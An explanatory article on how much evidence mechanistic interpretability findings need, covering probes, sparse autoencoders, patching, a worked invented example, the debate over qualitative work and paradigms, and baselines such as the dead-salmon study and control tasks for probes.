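# Rigour and speed in mechanistic interpretability: how much evidence a finding needs before it is published

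## What are researchers disagreeing about when they argue over rigour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that produce it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights, so researchers have to work out what the weights do by examining the trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern form of this work to studies of image classifiers that Chris Olah and others published between 2017 and 2020. Most of the work now concerns language models, and many researchers hope it will help detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

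Researchers disagree about how much evidence a claim about a neural network's internals needs before they share it.

### Basic concepts and methods

Most language models today are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads carry information between positions, while blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position separately. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, which add up to one. Researchers can print these weights to see where the head is drawing its information from.

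An activation is a number, or more often a vector of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

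A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example continues a repeated pattern, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. A later head, called the induction head, uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier B.

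Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from a model's activations. They collect activations from sentences with known labels, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. The SAE approximates an activation vector *h* as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary *D*, and training adjusts the dictionary to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Here *z* holds the amount of each direction, and λ sets how heavily training penalises using many of them. The researcher then names a direction after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

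Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If a researcher copies in one component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

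Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. A common method takes the average activation on requests that a chat model refuses, subtracts the average on requests that it accepts, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model runs. This can strongly change how readily some models refuse.

### One small finding and the evidence for it

Suppose a researcher studying a small model, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, suspects that the fourth head in layer seven tracks the subject of the sentence. The head and its numbers are invented, and the working times are rough guesses that assume the researcher already has working tools.

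She starts with a striking example, "The keys by the cabinet", where the head puts 80 per cent of its weight on "keys" at the last word. This is suggestive because the model must next choose between "are" and "is", and the right choice depends on "keys", not on the nearer noun. After ten minutes' work, though, she has only a hypothesis so far. Sharkey and colleagues warn that when people look at the inputs that activate a component most strongly, they tend to project their own concepts onto the network, and that plausible stories turn up even for arbitrarily chosen directions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of method on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and attention fails on all three.

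Next she looks for a correlation, which takes an afternoon. She gathers a thousand sentences and uses a parser to mark the subject of each. The head's largest attention weight falls on the subject in 71 per cent of them, so the keys sentence was not a fluke. But English subjects tend to come early in a sentence, so this result cannot distinguish a head that finds subjects from one that does something cruder, such as attending to early words.

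She spends the next half-day training a probe on the head's output to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and it gets 94 per cent of the held-out sentences right. This is evidence that the output contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural, which the attention weights alone could not show. The probe doesn't show whether later layers use that information. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses.

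So she ablates the head, replacing its output with its average over many sentences. The model's rate of choosing the right verb form falls from 92 to 84 per cent. The experiment needs only one extra run of the model per sentence and takes an hour or two. It gives her the first evidence that the network depends on the head for this task. She still can't say what the head contributes, because removing it may also have damaged other information that the verb depends on. If accuracy had not changed, she could not have ruled the head out either, because other components can compensate for a missing one.

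Patching is more specific. She needs pairs of prompts that line up word for word and differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The keys by the cabinet" and "The key by the cabinet". Her measure is the model's raw score (its logit) for "are" minus its raw score for "is". It comes to +3.0 on the plural prompt and −2.0 on the singular one. She reruns the singular prompt with this one head's output copied over from the plural run, and the measure rises to +0.5. In the notation of Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the effect of patching component *k* is

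Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run),

where the corrupted run is the singular prompt. That gives 0.5 − (−2.0) = 2.5 out of a possible 5.0, so the head restores half of the difference. Since the prompts differ only in the number of the subject, that half has to come from information about the number, or from something that always goes with it.

This takes her two or three days, because two hundred clean pairs are fiddly to build and she wants to run the test on all 144 heads. The score also depends on her choices. Lan and colleagues note that a badly chosen corruption can push activations outside the range the network normally produces, and that measuring probabilities, rather than the logits she used, can change which components look most important. Patching also can't show what the two prompts have in common.

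So far she has run no controls. They take another week, and they support her patching result but weaken her probing result. Ten other heads, picked at random, restore 3 per cent on average when she patches them, so her head's 50 per cent does stand out. To test the probe, she gives each noun an arbitrary label, A or B, trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and gets 88 per cent. The gap of only six points between the real task and the control task suggests that most of the original 94 per cent came from the probe memorising nouns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks in 2019, called this gap selectivity.

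Then she tries "Behind the cabinets the key on the hook", where the subject is not the first noun. The head puts its weight on "cabinets", and it does the same with the first noun in nearly every sentence built this way. The head tracks the first noun, which in English is usually the subject. Her earlier numbers, including the patching score, are still correct because the subject came first in every one of her pairs, but her description of the head was wrong.

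Finally, a second group spends several weeks testing the corrected claim with its own code and its own sentences. It finds that the head restores 41 per cent of the difference, and that in another model, trained from a different random starting point, a head in layer five behaves similarly but more weakly. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes results reproducibility, where a reimplementation of the method gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where a changed set-up still leads to the same conclusion, which is harder to achieve.

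### Three demands under one word

When a reviewer calls a paper like this one insufficiently rigorous, the complaint could be about quite different things.

A disagreement over rigour could be about causal validation. The reviewer wants the authors to intervene on the network and show that the component they describe produces the behaviour. They can do this by ablation, patching or steering, but not by observation alone, however extensive. Researchers have also developed formal criteria for whole circuits, such as whether the circuit alone can reproduce the behaviour.

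Or the reviewer may want baselines, which show what the same analysis would have produced if the claim were false. Random heads and arbitrary labels were the baselines in the example. Researchers can also run the analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Baselines also include rival methods. If an elaborate technique finds a concept no better than a linear probe does, its extra complexity hasn't helped to find that concept.

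A third matter is statistical care, which covers how many inputs a study tests, who picks them, and how much the results change with the data or the random seed. The invented researcher patched all 144 heads. If she reports the best one as though she had tested it alone, she overstates her evidence, and none of her interventions would fix that. At the customary 5 per cent threshold, about seven of the 144 heads would pass by chance even if none of them did anything. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) invites statisticians to develop corrections for searches like this, which may screen thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

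A piece of work can meet one of these demands and ignore the others. Patching a single hand-picked pair of prompts is a causal test with no baseline and no statistics. A probe scored against control labels over twenty random seeds has both, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Two people can therefore agree that the field needs more rigour and want entirely different work. Nguyen divides rigour differently, and one of his categories is conceptual rigour, the clarity of the terms themselves. Experiments can't supply this, because somebody has to decide what a word like "tracks" means.

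### The two positions

Stricter researchers hold that a claim about a mechanism should be presented as a hypothesis until it has held up under intervention, comparison and repetition. Sharkey and colleagues apply this standard to any description of what a component does, and regret that the field has so often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Barez and colleagues recommend that authors choose baselines before applying their method, vary the seeds and settings, and report failures and unfavourable measures along with the good ones. They accept that doing all of this takes a lot of resources and may not be feasible for large studies.

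At the other end, researchers hold that mechanistic interpretability is preparadigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field without agreed objects of study, methods or standards of evaluation. They argue that the pressing task in such a field is to find out what is there, and that a well-chosen example, shared early and described honestly, helps more than a month spent verifying one small claim. They consider strict requirements premature while nobody is sure which objects to apply them to.

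Most researchers fall somewhere between these positions, and they disagree largely about when the checks should come. Lan and colleagues think that the field benefited from its free-form beginnings and has now learnt enough to start setting minimal standards. Barez and colleagues accept the use of probes to generate hypotheses, provided that causal tests follow. Both allow for exploratory work, which is open-ended and meant to produce hypotheses, before confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance on data that played no part in forming it. People differ over how widely a claim may be shared between the two stages. Some would have the researcher post her attention pattern the same afternoon, with a note that she had tested nothing. Others would have her wait for the patching result, and some would also want her to try the sentence about the cabinets first.

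## Why do some researchers defend quick, qualitative work?

Some researchers defend sharing a finding early, sometimes as little more than a picture, because they judge the field to be young. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes this judgement explicit. The researchers, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, drew their evidence mostly from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They had spent thousands of hours studying its neurons one at a time.

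### A field without a paradigm

A paradigm, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. While a paradigm holds, researchers do what he called normal science, in which they solve puzzles and know roughly what a solution would look like. If too many puzzles resist them, the community enters a crisis and argues about fundamentals again until a new paradigm wins people over. Research without a working paradigm is extraordinary science, whether the community never had one or a crisis has weakened the one it had. Olah and colleagues described this as a period in which researchers struggle to be productive.

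Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked a paradigm of its own, so its researchers were borrowing standards of evaluation from neighbouring fields. Those with a machine learning background wanted benchmarks, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both test whether an interpretability method is useful, but a method can be useful without revealing anything true about the network. Olah and colleagues proposed borrowing from natural science instead. Researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make claims about it that experiments could falsify.

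Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, so they chose very small parts of one. A researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when she edits its weights, and for a small enough circuit she can work out the prediction mathematically. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. If that account is right, swapping the two sets of weights should produce a neuron that prefers upside-down cars. However, understanding one car detector reveals very little about how the whole network behaves.

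The work behind *Zoom In* wasn't always quick. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. They generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, looked at the photographs that made them fire most, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated the photographs to see whether the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also read the detection algorithm off the weights, checked that later neurons used the output to build circles and spirals, and set the weights of a curve detector by hand, which produced something that behaved much like the original. They thought this met the evidentiary standards of neuroscience, but they admitted their evidence was anecdotal for the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

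Olah and colleagues published that weaker claim anyway, and used the history of cell theory to explain why. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even though it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

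Olah and colleagues ended with the microscope, which by their account languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Some interpretability researchers worried that their own work was too qualitative to count as science, and Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. The comparison with biology is still popular. On Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms because the mechanisms of both emerge without anyone programming them.

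### What a number can hide

Olah and Jermyn made the argument more specific in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2024. They point out that nearly all researchers train in mature disciplines, because new sciences are rare. These researchers bring habits to interpretability that suit a field where people already know what to measure. In a new field, researchers first have to find out what there is to measure, just as people had to see cells before they could count white blood cells.

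Their first worry is that very different datasets can have nearly the same summary statistics, the single numbers that describe a lot of data. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small sets of points with almost exactly the same means, standard deviations and correlation (about 0.82). On a graph, the first is a loose cloud sloping upwards, the second a smooth arch, the third a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth a vertical stack with a single point far off to the side. Interpretability researchers compress their data far more, since one score may stand for millions of activations.

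A worse problem arises when nobody knows whether the number measures the right thing. Olah and Jermyn describe researchers defining a metric, asserting that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measuring it with great care. They compare this to what Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, which copies the outward forms of science without the substance. Suppose a researcher uses sparsity, the small number of features active at once, as a measure of how understandable the features are. Running ten more random seeds will give her a tighter error bar on the sparsity, but it won't help her find out whether people can understand the features. This is a serious objection to equating rigour with statistics.

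A single number can help a researcher choose between two hypotheses, but it seldom suggests a third. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment that separates general relativity from one particular rival because they have good reason to think that one of the few existing theories is true. A nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to know why the Sun shines could not have considered nuclear fusion. He could have carefully compared burning with gravitational contraction and picked the better explanation, and he would still have been wrong. The invented researcher with the attention head was in a similar position, because she didn't think of "tracks the first noun" until she tried an odd sentence.

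Olah and Jermyn think researchers in a young field rely on summary statistics partly because they are convenient. A line plot needs only one value per point, while richer data need a purpose-built interactive display. Olah and Jermyn also think these statistics are popular because they are defensible. A researcher who presents error bars in a familiar format can feel that, at worst, she is still doing science. They still see a place for measurement, and they expect good metrics to come from inspecting data closely. They ask researchers to be sceptical of a new metric at first and to keep going back to the data.

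### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn propose using the signal of structure to tell real qualitative findings from fanciful ones. This signal is any structure in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

Some researchers describe the evidence from an intricate, unexpected pattern as an informal relative of statistical significance. In a significance test, the researcher fixes a prediction and asks how easily chance could have produced the result. In qualitative work, she may notice a pattern she did not predict and conclude that it is far too intricate to be chance. Examples include Hooke's observation of cells and the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are themselves arranged along a curve that rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation.

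The test works even with cherry-picked examples, which normally make poor evidence. Hooke could have looked at hundreds of dull specimens, reported none of them, and still have shown that cells exist, because one sufficiently intricate example is enough to show that something exists. It isn't enough to support a claim about how often something happens, such as *Zoom In*'s claim that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction in activation space, is understandable.

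Olah and Jermyn's own caveat concerns saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced a classifier. These can look highly structured, and a map of a bird may trace the outline of every feather. But the photograph already contained that outline, so the map may reveal little about the network. Researchers found this for some methods when they randomised the network's weights and the maps hardly changed. Olah and Jermyn concede that the signal of structure can't give any confidence in such cases, and that researchers need some other principled argument or experiment. They advise checking every object that contributed to an observation before attributing the structure to any one of them.

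This advice lets researchers say when structure rules out an artefact. The weights between curve detectors are the easy case, because they do not depend on any input and researchers can plot them more or less directly. A saliency map also depends on the photograph and on the method that combines it with the network, so structure in the map may come from the photograph. The evidence that most researchers now collect about language models is closer to the saliency map. When they name a sparse autoencoder feature from the passages that activate it most, they are reading human-written text that is already full of themes. That is one reason to heed the warning in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* about plausible explanations of arbitrary directions.

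Observers can also see structure that isn't there. Around 1900, Percival Lowell and other astronomers mapped an elaborate network of canals on Mars that came only from their eyes and expectations. A fair comparison has to include Lowell's failure as well as Hooke's success.

Even when a striking picture is a sound signal, it shows only that something is there. Olah and Jermyn accept this about the curve-detector weights and leave their interpretation open to argument. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition that requires a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability to refer to real entities inside the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions. A striking picture can meet the first condition, but the researcher needs an experiment to meet the other two.

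### The tanh example

Olah and Jermyn's example of a misleading metric comes from their own team. Jermyn and three colleagues had described it a few weeks earlier in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes that the team asks readers to treat like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

The problem came from the usual penalty for training a sparse autoencoder, λ‖z‖₁, which grows with every unit of activation. For a single feature whose true amount is x, the autoencoder minimises (x − z)² + λz, which gives z = x − λ/2, so its estimate is always too low. With λ = 1 and a true amount of 5, the estimate is 4.5. Researchers call this shrinkage, and the team believed it was partly why the network performed worse when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations.

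They tried a different penalty,

(A/B) tanh(Bx),

where *x* is now the feature's activation and *A* and *B* are constants. For small activations the curve climbs at rate *A*, just as the old penalty climbs at rate λ. For large ones it flattens out, so a feature that is already strongly active costs nothing more if it grows. With *A* and *B* both set to 1, the shortfall in the example drops from 0.5 to less than a thousandth.

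The new autoencoders scored better on the metrics, preserving more of the network's performance at a given level of sparsity, often by a wide margin. But when the team looked at the features, it found them much harder to interpret. It traced the problem to features that were active far too often, some on more than a tenth of all tokens, which makes it hard for a feature to represent anything specific. The team varied both constants over a wide range but could not fix the problem, so it shelved the method.

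Within months, further work by the same team made the example's support for Olah and Jermyn less clear. In June 2024 the researchers scored 100 features from other kinds of autoencoder that also reduce shrinkage, without knowing which run each feature came from. They found no discernible difference between the runs. Some of these newer autoencoders also had features that activated very often, and at high sparsity these features seemed interpretable enough. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large, very sparse dictionaries.

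In August the team trained tanh autoencoders again, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the problem had gone. The autoencoders had about as many frequent features as the other new variants, and those features were roughly as interpretable. The team's best guess was that other changes to its training procedure had helped, but it ran no experiments to find out which. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) included a tanh penalty. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also included one in the loss function for *Circuit Tracing*, one of the company's best-known interpretability papers.

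In February, the team inspected features and found a real defect that the metrics had missed, but this didn't show that the defect came from tanh itself. The team had looked at features from only one training set-up, so its general verdict that the approach "no longer seems promising" went beyond the evidence. Anyone who gave up on tanh because of the note would have abandoned a method that Anthropic itself later adopted. To its credit, the team had labelled the result as preliminary, and it published the correction in the same place.

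By August the team had built automated tests in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read examples of what activates a feature and predicted which of two texts would activate it, or which of two features a text would activate. These tests turned inspection into a quantitative measure, as Olah and Jermyn had hoped. But the team chose among its candidate metrics by checking that they improved along with the training loss, which combines reconstruction and sparsity and is the kind of measure that had misled it in February. The choice is defensible because the team did this only for standard autoencoders, where it had more reason to trust the loss, though confidence in the new metric still rests partly on the loss.

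Inspecting features can also fail to reveal that an explanation is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues built their explanations from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what a network's MLPs compute. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* presents a toy model that is known to compute its answers in several steps. The transcoder can replace these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers, and common sparsity penalties favour this. Someone who inspected each feature, or measured how well the transcoder reproduced the network's output, might not notice the error. The researchers could detect it because they already knew how the toy model worked.

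### Was the field ever preparadigmatic?

All of this assumes that interpretability lacks a paradigm. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it has always had one, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. The field took from them the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. It also inherited methods. Interpretability researchers find out what a neuron responds to by collecting the inputs that excite it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with the visual system in 1959. Neuroscientists were also destroying or cooling parts of brains long before anybody ablated an attention head. Sharkey argues that the two fields even count similar findings as results, such as the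 human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, reported in 2005, and the artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump, reported in 2021.

He divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many machine learning researchers doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so simply showing some was a contribution. The second began around 2022 with the superposition hypothesis and sparse autoencoders. By 2025 he thought this wave was in crisis. Larger dictionaries split features into ever narrower ones, and attempts to use the features in practice had given mixed results.

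Sharkey calls the claim subjective and accepts that mechanistic interpretability might well be preparadigmatic if one sees it as part of machine learning, where it has had to fight for recognition. When a commenter asked what difference the answer makes to a working researcher, he said he wasn't sure that it was very relevant to action. Another commenter thought some of the parallels were superficial, because almost every science removes things to see what changes.

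Others think that Sharkey is mostly objecting to a word. One reader suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms, and several participants seemed to agree on that much. People who hold this view accept that candidates exist, such as the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, but complain that this hypothesis predicts too little. When a researcher fails to find a direction, she can't tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or her dataset is poor. Researchers also seem not to have settled on what they are studying. Barez and colleagues observe that people looking for the circuit behind the same behaviour may build it from whole attention and MLP modules, from learned features or from single neurons, and that their metrics are incompatible.

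If Sharkey is right, the argument that nobody yet knows how to judge this kind of work is somewhat weaker. Neuroscientists have judged claims about what neurons detect for decades, and Olah and colleagues appealed to their standards in 2020 and thanked them for pointing out weaknesses in the work. Interpretability researchers treated neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a major obstacle, but neuroscientists had perhaps been studying such neurons, under the name of mixed selectivity, since 1998. Sharkey guesses that knowing this would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a great deal.

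Inherited standards can also be poor. A commenter on Sharkey's post pointed to a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied neuroscientists' usual methods to a simulated microprocessor that engineers understand completely. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped one video game from starting but did not affect the others. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that these transistors were specific to that game. The methods revealed plenty of structure but explained little about how the chip processes information. Interpretability researchers who only match the evidence in a good neuroscience paper may therefore still be setting their standard too low.

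Sharkey's history also suggests that the value of a qualitative demonstration depends on what people still doubt. A picture of an understandable neuron was news when many experts thought no such neurons existed. Few interpretability researchers doubt it now, so another readable sparse autoencoder feature adds little unless its discoverers have checked it for the faults already found in such features. But a crisis reopens the fundamental questions, and Olah and Jermyn's argument about unknown hypotheses applies then as well as in a new field. Sharkey is working on a replacement for the second wave's methods, called parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. He acknowledges that it is not yet scalable or robust enough to prove its worth. It would make little sense to hold it back until it beats the older methods on tests designed for them.

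## What should a finding be compared with before it counts?

Researchers can reasonably wait a while before comparing a new method with older ones, but they have less excuse for not running the same analysis on something that contains nothing to find. The best-known example of this second comparison comes from neuroscience, where researchers used a dead fish.

### False positives in a dead salmon

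In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. For each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small blocks of space), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

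A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, about one test in a thousand passes by chance, or about eight in 8,064. The number can easily be higher, because the team smoothed the data, which makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

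Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and the invented researcher faced it when she patched all 144 heads. Suppose she now checks 600 SAE features for a correlation with a label, such as whether a film review is positive. If none of the features is related to the label, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 of them will pass a 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. If she finds 40, she should expect most of them to be false.

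She can correct for this by controlling the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of getting even one false positive across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value of 0.05 / 600, or about 0.00008. Or she can control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted results that are false. In the standard procedure, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, she ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no more than *k* × 0.05 / 600, and accepts every feature up to that rank. If she accepts 60 features, she should expect no more than about three to be false. Bonferroni misses more real effects, so the false discovery rate suits a search whose results somebody will test again.

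In the journal version of the poster, Bennett and colleagues pointed out that every major analysis package already included corrections for multiple comparisons. Yet only 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, and only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers skipped the corrections because they didn't want to lose results. They allowed a looser threshold for choosing which regions to examine, as long as the researcher then tested those regions on separate data. That rule would suit exploratory work in interpretability too.

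### Saliency maps from random networks

Correcting for the number of tests removes only the results that chance produced. An analysis can also consistently give strong results for reasons other than the claimed mechanism. To catch this, researchers run the analysis on a null model, which lacks the mechanism.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random networks in this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for, say, "bird". Other methods adjust the gradient to get a cleaner picture. For example, Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

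The team replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. It also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but could only guess on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned about images and labels, it should look different for these networks than for normally trained ones.

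The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however much of the network the team randomised. The result for Integrated Gradients, which roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the maps still correlated with the originals when the team ignored plus and minus signs. When the team included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

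Adebayo and colleagues traced some of these failures to the architecture. They showed that a single random filter of the kind image networks use produces maps that resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained network.

Later work made the verdict on Guided BackProp less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed on these images, because their maps from trained networks picked out the right object and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided BackProp probably failed earlier because the main object dominates an ordinary photograph, so a map of its edges looks much like a map of what the network uses. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another. Researchers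 still run the original test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained model, so a researcher may credit the network with something the probe learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, with the kind of control that the invented researcher used. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the control task gave each distinct word one random tag wherever it appeared. Selectivity is again the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

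The table gives their main results, in per cent. The control accuracies in the last two rows follow from the other two columns.

| Probe | Source of activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
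| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Accuracy on the real task barely varies, while accuracy on the control task ranges from 65 to 93 per cent. Because the larger probe could memorise so well, its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

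The untrained network, which kept ELMo's basic word vectors but had random weights above them, is a separate control. ELMo's second layer beats it by 10.8 points in selectivity but by only 0.3 points in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the second layer relied much less on recognising individual words. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that training had added nothing about parts of speech to that layer.

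Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. They may be right, but high selectivity isn't evidence that the network learned the property in training, since a linear probe on the untrained network also reached a selectivity of 20.6.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but thought the control task was too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels take fewer bits when they follow a simple pattern in the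 activations than when a probe must memorise them. They argued that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers gave a language model a learned prompt instead of training a separate classifier. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe they tested. Their other experiments suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone, not the network.

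A control works best when it targets the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all the activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could score from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, to check that the probe could tell successes from failures at the same position.

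The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often use a language model to score how interpretable SAE features are, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2024. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether features from untrained networks would score as well, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

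They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained model with four alternatives:

- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, left in place along with the matching output table
- the model's actual weights from before training began
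- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They expected the last, a control, to score at chance. They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

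On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. Among the smallest models, random networks scored relatively low, consistent with an earlier Anthropic result that these scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A check that separates trained from random networks in small models can therefore fail to do so in larger ones.

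Heap and colleagues found that one measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, separated trained from random networks. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained network, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

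They tested one family of models and mainly used one collection of text and one explaining model. They conclude only that high average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs on trained networks find more than SAEs on random ones, without claiming that the former find nothing more.

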